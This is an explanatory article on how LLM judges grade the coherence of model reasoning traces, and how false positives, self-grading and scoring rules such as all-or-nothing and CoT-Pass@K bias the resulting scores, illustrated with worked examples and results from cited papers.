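# How false positives and self-grading by LLM judges inflate coherence scores

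## What an LLM judge measures when it scores coherence

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that researchers prompt to grade text, usually text that another language model has written. Judges score chatbot replies, summaries and the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers a question. One quality researchers ask judges to assess in reasoning is coherence, which is roughly whether each step follows from the steps before it. The coherence score is the average of the judge's verdicts over many questions.

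A coherence score depends on the judge as well as on the reasoning. A judge that accepts steps that do not follow can score reasoning as more coherent than it is. Some evaluations also use self-grading, in which a model judges its own reasoning. Whatever led the model to make a mistake may then also lead it to accept that mistake.

### From a question to a score

A language model, the responder, receives a question and writes a reasoning trace, the sequence of steps that leads to an answer. A script then cuts the trace into steps, often at the ends of sentences or at blank lines. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, note that these rules can produce steps of uneven size, because a model's layout depends heavily on its training data. Some researchers use a language model to cut the trace instead. The choice affects the average, because a trace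 that puts three inferences in one sentence gets one verdict, while a trace that spreads them out gets three.

The judge then gets a grading prompt, which contains the question, all or part of the trace, a description of the quality to grade and instructions for the reply. The judge may have to grade the whole trace, find the first wrong step, or grade a single step after reading only the question and the earlier steps. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), for instance, the judge reads a problem and a finished solution, writes out its own check and ends with a yes-or-no verdict. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), the usual summary of such verdicts is the fraction of responses that the judge calls correct.

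Other evaluations have LLM judges give scores on a scale. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) tests whether a new training method improves the reasoning of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers drew 100 questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro and asked several LLMs to rate the model's traces from before and after training. The judges rated factuality, validity, coherence and utility from 1 to 5. Each judge rated each trace eight times, and the paper reports the mean and standard deviation. All the judges gave higher scores after training. Repeated ratings show how much a judge's scores vary, but they can't reveal an error the judge makes every time. The paper acknowledges that this kind of grading cannot replace expert annotation.

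The format of the prompt also affects the result. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, had one judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, score responses one at a time on a five-point scale and also compare them in pairs. The two methods conflicted in 23.32% of pairs, for example when the response with the lower score won the comparison. Outside reasoning, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, re-graded identical model outputs with different judges and cut-off rules. The share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

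### Why models took over from human graders

Researchers turned to LLM judges mainly because of cost. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly" and tried OpenAI's GPT-4 as a substitute. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, had 80 multi-turn questions. Most were open-ended, so a simple program couldn't check the replies against an answer key. GPT-4's judgments matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

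*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) treats grading as form-filling. The judge reads a task description, a criterion and a list of evaluation steps that it has generated itself, then gives a mark from 1 to 5. The final score is a weighted sum, Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ, where p(sᵢ) is the probability the model gives to each possible mark sᵢ. On news summaries, the rank correlation between GPT-4's scores and human ratings averaged 0.514 over four qualities and was 0.582 for coherence, where 1 would mean the same ranking. The method beat earlier automatic metrics on average, but with correlations of this size, its scores can still differ considerably from human ratings of individual summaries.

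Neither result shows that a judge can check an argument. Zheng and colleagues also gave GPT-4 ten mathematics questions, each with answers from two models shown in both orders. GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt, and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. Twenty trials on a 2023 model reveal little about the error rates of current judges, but they show that a model can match people's preferences well and still grade mathematics poorly.

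### A right answer from a wrong step

Take a short problem. A tank holds 20 litres of water and leaks 2 litres an hour. How much is left after 2 hours? A responder writes:

1. The tank leaks 2 litres an hour, and it leaks for 2 hours.
2. So it loses 2 + 2 = 4 litres.
3. 20 − 4 = 16, so 16 litres are left.

The final answer is correct, so a benchmark that checks only final answers gives this solution full marks. But step 2 is wrong. It adds the rate and the number of hours when it should multiply them, and it gets the right loss only because 2 + 2 equals 2 × 2. Over three hours, the same method would give 5 litres instead of 6.

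A step is valid if it is logically correct given the question and the earlier steps. In the tank solution, steps 1 and 3 are valid and step 2 is not. Coherence is the degree to which each step follows from, and is supported by, the steps before it. Lee and Hockenmaier define it more narrowly, calling a step coherent if the previous steps satisfy its preconditions. In their example of a failure, the step "Next, we add 42 to 16" appears with no earlier explanation of where the 42 came from. By their definition, every step of the tank solution is coherent, because step 2 uses two numbers from step 1 and step 3 uses the result of step 2.

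Without step 2, the trace jumps from the leak rate to 20 − 4 = 16, and no earlier step derives the 4. The last step is still valid, because a reader can deduce the 4 from the question, but it is no longer coherent. Lee and Hockenmaier make the general point that omitting a step can make the next one incoherent without making it invalid.

| Trace | Final answer | Valid steps | Coherent steps (Lee and Hockenmaier's test) |
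|---|---|---|---|
| As written | correct | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Without step 2 | correct | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The rule for combining steps widens the gap. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (Do, Hwang et al., 2025) scores a whole solution 1 for a quality if every step has it, and 0 otherwise. Under that rule, the trace as written scores 0 for validity and 1 for coherence, and the shortened trace scores 1 for validity and 0 for coherence. The paper's definition of coherence is also worded more strictly, requiring each step to *logically follow* from the preceding ones. An annotator who took that literally could fail step 2 on coherence too.

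Lee and Hockenmaier's survey draws four criteria from a literature with no standard terms: groundedness, validity, coherence and utility. A step is grounded if it is true to the question and any evidence supplied with it, and it has utility if it helps to reach the correct answer. A single step can fail several criteria at once. Many papers treat coherence as a subtype of validity, and there is some practical reason to do so. On PRMBench, a test set for step-level graders, models that are good at spotting contradictions between steps also tend to be good at spotting missing premises. Lee and Hockenmaier warn that this correlation does not make the two criteria the same.

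None of the four criteria measures whether the trace records how the model reached its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) treats that as a separate property, faithfulness, and a trace can be a sound argument without being faithful.

Flawed traces with right answers are common on hard problems. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a figure of 51.8% for the olympiad-level Omni-MATH problems in the ProcessBench test set. Do and colleagues had experts in mathematics education label every step of 100 solutions to grade-school problems, half of which contained an invalid step. Among the flawed solutions, those whose steps were all coherent and relevant to the problem reached the right answer 52% of the time, against 24% for the rest. These percentages are imprecise because there were only about fifty flawed solutions, but the experts clearly judged some invalid solutions to be coherent.

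Coherence is also the harder of the two to label, because readers disagree about how much a writer may leave unsaid. Lee and Hockenmaier mention a step in a collection of science explanations, "A part of something is present in that something", which one research team annotated as necessary and another as unnecessary. Readers also often miss gaps. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in machine-written moral reasoning about images and asked 800 people whether the reasoning contained a mistake. Participants flagged 69.0% of the chains with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with a missing premise or step, the flaw that most directly breaks coherence in the survey's sense. Models given the same task also caught missing premises and steps least reliably. Moral reasoning has no answer key, so these rates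 may not carry over to mathematics.

### Other quantities under the same name

Coherence scores from different papers may measure very different things. G-Eval uses the word for readable prose, meaning a summary that is "well-structured and well-organized" and builds from sentence to sentence. A fluent argument with a false step could score well on that criterion. *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline* (2026) still uses G-Eval's prompt as a baseline. Even metrics built for reasoning can measure style. According to *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces* (2026), one component of ROSCOE, a suite of reasoning metrics from 2023, scores surface fluency and syntax. The same paper distinguishes local coherence, or how well the preceding context supports a step, from global coherence, or whether the whole trace forms a consistent explanation of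 its conclusion.

In some studies, coherence means that the final answer follows from the stated reasoning, whether or not that reasoning is right. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 language models 60 graduate problems in microeconomics and used xAI's Grok 4.3 as the judge. When the prompt asked for an explanation, the judge marked 85.9% of responses coherent but found that only 57.9% had reasoning that matched the worked solution. Adding an irrelevant passage to the problem lowered the share with correct reasoning to 45.9%, while coherence barely changed, at 84.6%. A wrong derivation that leads to its own wrong answer is correctly marked coherent under this definition. Treating the 85.9% as a measure of sound reasoning would therefore overstate it by 28 percentage points, even if the judge made no mistakes.

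Coherence can also mean consistency across many replies to the same question, rather than within a single trace. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) put each of 175 questions to a model 20 times and had a judge group the replies by position, treating two positions as different only if no single agent could sincerely hold both. They measured incoherence as the entropy H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the share of replies in group k. H is zero when all the replies are compatible, even if the model gives the same invalid argument 20 times. The OpenAI and Anthropic models they tested averaged about 1.06 effective positions per question.

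### The four outcomes of a verdict

To measure a judge's errors, researchers need a trusted label for each step to compare with the judge's verdict. Each comparison has four possible outcomes. The counts below describe an invented set of 100 steps and a judge with error rates from an illustration in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
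| Step is sound (60) | correct acceptance: 54 | **false alarm**: 6 |
| Step is flawed (40) | **false positive**: 12 | correct rejection: 28 |

A false positive is a flawed step or response that the judge accepts as sound. For example, passing step 2 of the tank solution is a false positive for validity. A false alarm is a sound step or response that the judge rejects. Sensitivity is the share of sound items that the judge accepts, here 54/60 = 0.90. Specificity is the share of flawed items that it rejects, here 28/40 = 0.70. The false-positive rate is one minus the specificity, or 0.30.

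The judge in the table agrees with the labels on 82 of 100 steps but still passes nearly a third of the flawed ones. Overall agreement hides these errors most easily when flawed steps are rare. Do and colleagues report that a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, matched the experts' coherence labels on 83.9% of steps in the grade-school set when it read whole solutions. Its macro-F1, which gives coherent and incoherent steps equal weight, was only 0.498. A judge that accepted almost every step would produce similar figures if most steps were sound. On the same task, GPT-4o had 91.2% agreement and a macro-F1 of 0.759.

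The *share of errors* that are false positives differs from the false-positive rate. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, 60–65% of the three best judges' wrong verdicts accepted an incorrect solution. In the table above, false positives make up 12 of 18 errors, or 67%, while the false-positive rate is 30%. The share depends on the number of flawed items in the test set, so it doesn't show on its own how lenient a judge is.

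Papers also use "false positive" for different mistakes. *SLMJury* uses it for an accepted flaw, because a positive verdict there means "correct". When the task is to detect something bad, a false positive is instead a report of a problem that isn't there. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), which tests judges on answers drawn from source passages, tries to induce a false claim and counts a false positive when the judge flags an answer that avoided it, which is a false alarm in the terms above. Gupta and colleagues likewise report a false-positive rate for honest statements that a deception detector labels deceptive.

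*Eval-Pair Matrix* also shows that a judge's error rates are meaningful only if the trusted label and the judge's verdict use the same criterion. Human reviewers examined 25 of the paper's apparent false positives and confirmed none of them: 22 answers contained some other factual error, 2 had the wrong label and 1 was unclear. The label recorded whether the answer had adopted the induced claim, while the judge was told to flag any error against the sources.

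In research on mathematical reasoning, "false positive" can describe the solution rather than the judge's verdict. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) and *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) both use it for a response with a correct final answer and flawed reasoning. The tank solution would be a false positive in both papers even if a judge caught the mistake, because the check that failed was the comparison of final answers. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by calling sensitivity the true-accept rate and one minus specificity the false-accept rate.

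## How judge errors pass into a coherence score

A judge raises a coherence score when it accepts a flawed step (a false positive) and lowers the score when it rejects a sound one (a false alarm). The size of each effect depends on how often the judge makes that error and on how many flawed and sound steps the reasoning contains. The same judge can therefore overrate a weak responder, whose reasoning has more flawed steps to accept, and underrate a strong one.

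### The expected score

Let θ be the true share of sound items, which may be single steps or whole traces. The judge accepts sound items at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and it accepts flawed items at its false-positive rate. On average it will report:

expected score = sensitivity × θ + false-positive rate × (1 − θ)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* illustrates this with a false positive rate of 0.3 and a false alarm rate of 0.1, the same rates used for the invented set of 100 steps above. On that set, the judge would report a score of 0.66 when the true score is 0.60. If only 40 of the steps were sound, the judge would accept 36 of those and 18 flawed ones, giving a score of 0.54 when the true score is 0.40.

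| True share of sound steps | Sound steps accepted | Flawed steps accepted | Reported score | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | +0.30 |
| 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.54 | +0.14 |
| 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.66 | +0.06 |
| 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.075 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.84 | −0.06 |
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

The score is too high when θ is below 0.75 and too low when θ is above it. At exactly 0.75, the two kinds of error cancel, so the average score is right even though the judge misgrades 15% of the steps. In general, the errors cancel when θ equals the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the false-positive and false-alarm rates, which here is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1).

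A high false-positive rate therefore doesn't prove that a particular score is inflated. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) compared LLM judges with human graders on nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. The judges that agreed best with the humans tended to reject correct answers (false alarms) more often than they accepted wrong ones (false positives), which would push their scores below the human ones. Those judges had reference answers and were grading short facts, whereas judges of reasoning often have no reference.

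### Comparing two models

The formula can also be written as a straight line:

expected score = false-positive rate + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ

The slope scales the gap between two models' scores. In the running example, it is 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6. Two models with true scores of 0.40 and 0.60 would get 0.54 and 0.66, so a lead of 20 points shrinks to 12. False positives raise both scores and narrow the gap between them. Detecting the smaller gap with the same statistical confidence takes about 2.7 times as many items.

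If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the slope is zero. The judge then accepts flawed steps as often as sound ones, and every model gets the same expected score. If they add up to less than 1, the ranking reverses.

If the slope is positive and the same for every model, even a poor judge preserves the models' ranking on average. Thakur and colleagues found an example in Mistral 7B, a small open model. Its verdicts agreed only moderately with human verdicts after correcting for chance, but its ranking of the nine models had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking. Another small judge, Gemma 2B, gave some models higher scores than the human graders did and gave others much lower scores. This doesn't prove that Gemma 2B's error rates differed between models, since fixed error rates can also raise some scores and lower others.

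Error rates that differ between models are a bigger problem. Suppose two models both have a true score of 0.60, and the judge accepts 90% of the sound steps from each. If it also accepts 30% of one model's flawed steps and 50% of the other's, the scores are 0.66 and 0.74. The judge's errors cause the entire eight-point gap. Self-grading could have this effect if a model accepts more of its own mistakes than of other models' mistakes.

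Judge errors can change rankings in practice. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* ranks six older chatbots by how often people preferred their replies in Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models. The researchers then replaced the human votes with an LLM judge's verdicts and repeated the ranking on 100 random subsets of the data. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the order never matched the human one. The average rank correlation was 0.867, equivalent to swapping one of the fifteen pairs of models. With GPT-4.1, the order matched in 86% of the subsets. The subsets overlap heavily, so these are not 100 independent tests, and the data measure preference between chatbot replies rather than coherence. Still, a judge with the same error rates for all six models would misorder them only by chance.

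### Why high accuracy can hide the problem

A judge's accuracy limits the bias in a coherence score, but only on the items where someone measured that accuracy. With yes-or-no verdicts, the error in the score is the number of false positives (incoherent items marked coherent) minus the number of false negatives (coherent items marked incoherent), divided by the total number of items. The size of this error can't exceed the share of items the judge gets wrong, so a judge that is 91% accurate on a set can misstate the score for that set by at most 9 percentage points.

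The same judge can do far worse on a set with more flaws. An example is a judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25, close to the rates that *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports among LLM judges of programming feedback.

| | 92.5% of items sound | 50% of items sound |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy | 90.7% | 60.5% |
| Reported score | 0.944 | 0.855 |
| Overstatement | 1.9 points | 35.5 points |

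On the first set, the judge looks good and the reported score is nearly right, although accepting everything would have been slightly more accurate, at 92.5%. From the first set to the second, the true score falls by 42.5 points but the reported score falls by only 9. Anyone who tested this judge on a strong model's answers to easy questions, then used it on a weaker model or harder questions, would miss most of the drop in quality.

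Collections of reasoning steps can be just as lopsided. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024) introduced REVEAL, a set of model-written answers to questions that need several facts or inferences. In its main part, human annotators marked 1,063 of 1,250 logical steps as correct. Every prompted judge tended to accept steps. The judges' F1 scores were above 85% on correct steps but only about 33–47% on incorrect ones. F1 combines how many steps of a kind a judge finds with how often it is right when it reports one. The judges were models from 2023 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence about current judges.

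Averages over several models can hide errors too. Thakur and colleagues report that judges with more than 90% agreement could still give scores that differed from the human score by more than 10 points. Both figures can't be true of a single set of yes-or-no verdicts, but they are compatible if, for example, the agreement is averaged over all nine models and the 10-point error is for one of them.

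### When every step must pass

So far the score has been a plain average of verdicts. Many evaluations instead use the all-or-nothing rule from the tank example. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, writes this rule as a product of the step verdicts, each 1 or 0.

The rule for combining step grades into a score changes what the score measures, even when every grade is correct. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), human annotators checked 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the three models tested, got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

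With an imperfect judge, errors also build up from step to step. Take a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.25 for single steps, and assume that its verdicts on different steps are independent once we know which steps are sound. For a trace of eight steps:

| Flawed steps in the trace | Calculation | Chance that the trace passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95⁸ | 66% |
| 1 | 0.95⁷ × 0.25 | 17% |
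| 4 | 0.95⁴ × 0.25⁴ | 0.3% |

A trace with one flawed step passes less often than that step would on its own, because a judge that misses the flaw may still reject a sound step. The trace then fails, as it should, but because of the judge's mistake and not the flaw. A fully sound trace fails a third of the time, because the judge can wrongly reject any of its eight steps.

The resulting score can easily be too low. If 60% of the traces are sound and the rest have one flaw each, the expected score is 0.6 × 0.66 + 0.4 × 0.17, or about 0.47. At these rates, the expected score is too low whenever more than about 34% of the traces are sound. The score also penalises length. A flawless trace of 20 steps would pass only 36% of the time, so a responder that spells out its reasoning could score lower than one that writes the same argument in fewer steps. The script that divides a trace into steps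 can also lower the score by dividing it more finely.

REVEAL offers a rough comparison between requiring every step to pass and giving a single verdict on the whole answer. Combining step verdicts gave an F1 of 80–87% on flawed answers, against 35–55% for a single verdict. Both methods did badly on sound answers, with F1 between 30% and 56%, partly because only a fifth of the test answers were sound and F1 tends to be lower for the rarer kind. The comparison also covers more than logic, because a sound answer needed support in the supplied Wikipedia passages for every factual claim. Still, judges that were lenient with single steps became much better at catching flawed answers when every step had to pass, which fits the arithmetic.

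If the judge's false alarms cluster in a few traces instead of occurring independently, perhaps because it penalizes a certain writing style, most sound traces will have none. With a 5% false-alarm rate per step, between 60% and 95% of sound eight-step traces could pass, depending on how the false alarms are grouped. If they are independent, 66% pass, which is near the bottom of that range.

Published error rates may also describe whole traces, and multiplying those rates across steps would be a mistake. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026), for example, defines the true positive rate as the share of fully correct solutions in which the judge accepts every step. It defines the true negative rate as the share of incorrect solutions in which the judge identifies the step containing the error. A judge that rejects an incorrect solution but blames a correct step gets no credit, so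 one minus the true negative rate is larger than the share of incorrect solutions it accepts.

### When one good trace is enough

Other benchmarks sample several responses to each question and count the question as passed if at least one response succeeds. This rule makes a false positive more likely, because each extra flawed trace is another one the judge might wrongly accept.

Suppose a model writes four traces for a problem, all flawed, and the judge has a false-positive rate of 0.25 for whole traces. If its four verdicts are independent, it accepts at least one trace with probability 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. The problem then counts as a success even though the model never produced a sound argument. With 16 flawed traces, the probability is 99%.

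Assuming independence probably makes these figures too high. One model's traces for the same problem often repeat the same mistake, and a judge that misses it once may well miss it again. If the judge always gave all four traces the same verdict, the probability would stay at 25%.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports how strongly errors cluster in a different setting, across judges rather than within one. The errors of any two of its ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. If one judge's verdicts on four flawed traces had the same correlation, the 68% would fall to about 57% under the beta-binomial, a standard model of clustered yes-or-no outcomes. The correlation for one judge and one problem could be much higher.

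Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model by rewarding it when a program confirms its final answer. Researchers often test its effects with Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K sampled answers is correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts an answer only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT) behind it are correct, and applies it on a large scale. An 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judges the reasoning.

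For each problem they collect G responses and count the number D that have both a correct answer and reasoning that the judge accepts. The score is the chance that K responses drawn from the G include at least one of these:

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K)

Here C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. Suppose none of the responses should count, but the judge wrongly accepts one. D is then 1 instead of 0, and the score for that problem is K/G instead of 0. When K equals G, one false positive gives the problem a score of 1. Wen and colleagues tested values of K up to 1,024. If 100 flawed traces for a problem reach the right answer, even a judge with a false-positive rate of 1% would accept at least one of them 63% of the time, again assuming its errors are independent.

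Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their judge makes both false-positive and false-negative errors, and they had it check each trace several times. They report results under three rules, which accept a trace if any check passes it, if most do, or if all do. With three independent checks and a false-positive rate of 0.25, a flawed trace would pass 58% of the time under the first rule, 16% under the second and 2% under the third. The stricter rules remove only random errors, so a flaw that the judge misses on every check would still get through.

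The RLVR-trained model's advantage under CoT-Pass@K probably doesn't depend on the judge's leniency. Under ordinary Pass@K, the untrained base model caught up with the trained model as K grew. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead at every K on two sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even when a solution had to pass every one of the judge's repeated checks. Manual inspection showed that the base model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning, so equal leniency towards both models would have helped the base model more and narrowed the gap. The trained model's mistakes may instead have been harder for the judge to spot, and repeated checks by the same judge can't rule that out. The advantage was also less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on a third that includes many physics problems.

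### A coherence score for grade-school problems

In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) combine an LLM judge, a one-is-enough rule and a score they call trace coherence. They wanted to know how RLVR affects a model's reasoning steps, since it rewards only the final answer. They trained a very small model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, on the grade-school word problems in GSM8K and compared its traces with those of the base model.

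The judge, GPT-4o, translated each response into first-order logic, a formal notation for statements and inferences, and listed any errors under four headings: false premise, false rule, calculator error and format error. A response with no listed errors counted as error-free. The "false rule" heading includes missing steps; in one example in the prompt, a solution fails because it gives the correct price per acorn without showing the division. Trace coherence is broader than coherence in Lee and Hockenmaier's sense because a misread question or a calculation error also counts against it.

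The researchers sampled 1, 4 or 16 responses per problem and looked only at those with a correct final answer. A problem counted as coherent if the judge found at least one of these responses error-free. On problems that only the trained model solved, its coherence was about 85%, against 0% for the base model. On problems that both models solved, the trained model reached up to 96%, which the paper describes as a consistent improvement over the base model.

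The 0% does not measure the quality of the base model's reasoning. The problems were selected because the base model gave no correct answer to them, and the rule excludes every trace with a wrong answer. A careful argument with one error at the end would score zero, as would nonsense. The rise from 0% to 85% therefore mainly shows that the trained model solved problems the base model could not. Because the score never credits a trace with a wrong answer, it is also hard to support the paper's statement that RLVR improves coherence without necessarily producing correct solutions.

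Only the problems that both models solved allow a direct comparison, and there the result depends on the judge. Samineni and colleagues tested GPT-4o on responses that people had labelled, 25 for each type of error and 100 without errors. Its accuracy was 57.8%. That is low, but it doesn't reveal how often GPT-4o accepted a flawed response, because the figure mixes three kinds of mistake:

- GPT-4o finds no error in a flawed response. This is a false positive and can raise the coherence score.
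- GPT-4o finds an error but puts it under the wrong heading. The response still fails, so the coherence score doesn't change.
- GPT-4o reports an error in a sound response. This is a false alarm and can lower the score.

If the 57.8% accuracy is a simple share of the 200 responses, half of them flawed, the false-positive rate could be anything from 0 to about 84%. It would be 0 if every flawed response received an error label, even the wrong one. If the 57.8% is instead an average over the five categories (four types of error and no error), the upper limit is about 53%. The paper also notes that GPT-4o missed many format errors, such as a final answer without the required box, which lowers the accuracy but has little to do with reasoning.

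The prompt gives some reason to expect false positives because it instructs the judge to be conservative and not to flag an error when in doubt. That instruction reduces false alarms but lets more uncertain steps through.

Very different levels of true coherence would fit the reported 85%. With one response per problem and a judge sensitivity of 0.95, the expected score is 85% if 86% of the traces are error-free and the judge accepts a quarter of the rest. It is also 85% if only half are error-free and the judge accepts three quarters of the rest. The published accuracy can't distinguish these two cases if it is a plain share of the responses.

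With 4 or 16 responses, the one-is-enough rule gives flawed traces more chances to pass, but the coherence figure stayed near 85%. This doesn't show that false positives were rare, because the set of problems changes too. With 16 responses, the set contains only problems that the base model failed 16 times in a row. These are likely to be harder, and the trained model may have produced few correct answers for the judge to assess.

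Samineni and colleagues use trace coherence as a proxy for validity because formally checking every step is not practical at scale. Under their definition, a trace can be coherent without being valid, though every valid trace is coherent. They warn against treating a gain in coherence as a gain in correctness without formal evaluation. This warning would apply even if GPT-4o had tagged every response correctly.

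## How a judge comes to accept a flawed step

A false-positive rate shows how often a judge accepts flawed steps, but not why. To find out why, some researchers alter a sound solution and check whether the judge detects the change, while others read the explanation the judge writes before its grade. In these explanations, judges fill in reasoning that the solution leaves out, and they let a right answer or a promising method make up for a wrong step. Sometimes they describe an error accurately but deduct very little for it. An explanation is weaker evidence than a controlled change because, like any reasoning trace, it may not show what produced the verdict.

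### Filling in missing reasoning

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicGraph*, built 900 logic puzzles in which a model must prove a conclusion from a list of facts and rules, in as many different ways as it can. Each step names the premises it uses. One puzzle contains this rule, in shortened notation:

Rule 5: Operational and Dispensers → Controlled

In a puzzle that gave Dispensers as a fact, the open reasoning model QwQ-32B showed in its first step that Operational was true. In its second step, it concluded Controlled from those two statements without citing Rule 5. Controlled does not follow without that rule, so a formal verifier rejected the step, but the LLM judges accepted it. When another model made the same inference and cited Rule 5, the verifier and the judges all accepted it.

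Wu and colleagues call this a gap-filling bias. They suggest that the judge fills in the missing rule from the context or its own knowledge, and so grades how plausible the conclusion is instead of whether the cited premises imply it.

Rule 5 was in the puzzle, so the conclusion is true and a reader with the whole puzzle can see why. The step is arguably valid, but it fails the stricter test of whether the premises it cites are enough. The last step of the shortened tank solution had a similar gap. A judge will miss such gaps if it checks whether the conclusion is right instead of whether the step justifies it.

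The verifier can't make that mistake in the same way, because its LLM only translates each step into the notation of Prover9, a program that checks logical proofs. Prover9 then tests whether the cited premises imply the step's conclusion, and whether the premises used in the whole proof imply the final conclusion. The LLM could still fill the gap while translating by adding a premise the step never cited, but the results suggest this is rare. The table shows how often each method agreed with the human annotators, four graduate students among the paper's own authors.

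| Method | Agreement on steps | Agreement on whole proofs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as judge | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as judge, thinking mode | 87.2% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro as judge | 86.1% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as translator, with Prover9 | 97.6% | 94.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as translator, with Prover9 | 98.8% | 95.2% |

As a judge, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp disagreed with the annotators on 23% of steps, but on only 1% when it translated the steps and Prover9 checked them. It did worse as a judge despite having reference solutions, which the verifier lacked. The model could evidently read the steps well enough, so most of its errors as a judge probably came from checking the logic.

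These figures don't show how many of the judges' errors were false positives. The paper also describes a false alarm from the same puzzle, in which DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, acting as a judge, rejected a valid step that the verifier accepted. The proof had established that at least one of two statements was true and that each ruled out an infection, and it concluded in a single step that there was no infection. Wu and colleagues attribute the mistake to the amount of logic packed into that step. The same judge can therefore accept a step with a missing premise and reject a valid one because it is dense.

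The two most prominent kinds of error in these proofs were conclusions that do not follow from the cited premises and premises that are relevant but insufficient. About 90% of Gemini 3 Pro's proofs were valid, compared with about 10% of GPT-5.1's, so a judge that accepted a fifth of the flawed proofs would add about 2 percentage points to Gemini 3 Pro's score and 18 to GPT-5.1's.

### Solutions with steps deleted

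Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, measured gap-filling by deleting steps from solutions. They started with PRM800K, a collection of model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems in which people have labelled each step. They kept 450 solutions that had at least five steps, all labelled correct. The median length was 13 steps. The paper tests "causality" (whether each step follows from the earlier ones) and "coverage" (whether the essential intermediate steps are present), both of which are close to coherence. Although it describes its subject as faithfulness, it doesn't test whether the solution records how the model reached its answer.

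For the coverage test, the researchers randomly deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the steps in the middle of each solution, between 30% and 90% of the way through. A 13-step solution therefore loses one step at the lowest level and six at the highest. Three judges then scored the remaining text from 0 to 4. A 4 means all the reasoning is present, a 3 means most of it is, and a 2 means several important steps are missing. The prompt gives the example of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4, where the solution reads only "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5". This solution earns a 2 because the reader has to work out where the 25 came from.

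| Middle steps deleted | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 | 3.47 |
| 30% | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 | 3.06 |
| 50% | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 | 2.44 |
| 70% | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 | 2.17 |

With 70% of the middle steps deleted, the average scores were still close to 3. From the lowest to the highest deletion level, the reference score fell by 1.30 points, while the judges' scores fell by 0.61 to 0.87, only about half to two thirds as much. The judges were also poor at identifying which solutions had lost the most. At 70% deletion, the rank correlation with the reference was 0.33 for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini and 0.15 for DeepSeek-V3.1.

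GPT-4.1, rather than human graders, wrote the reference scores. It used the same scoring guide as the judges but could also see the original solution and a list of the deleted steps. GPT-4.1 was also one of the three judges measured against those scores. Mittal and Arike argue that this gave it no great advantage, since o4-mini's average was closer to the reference at every level of deletion. Their argument addresses favouritism between the judges, but it doesn't show that the reference scores are right. Seeing the list of deletions may have led GPT-4.1 to give low scores even where the missing steps weren't needed.

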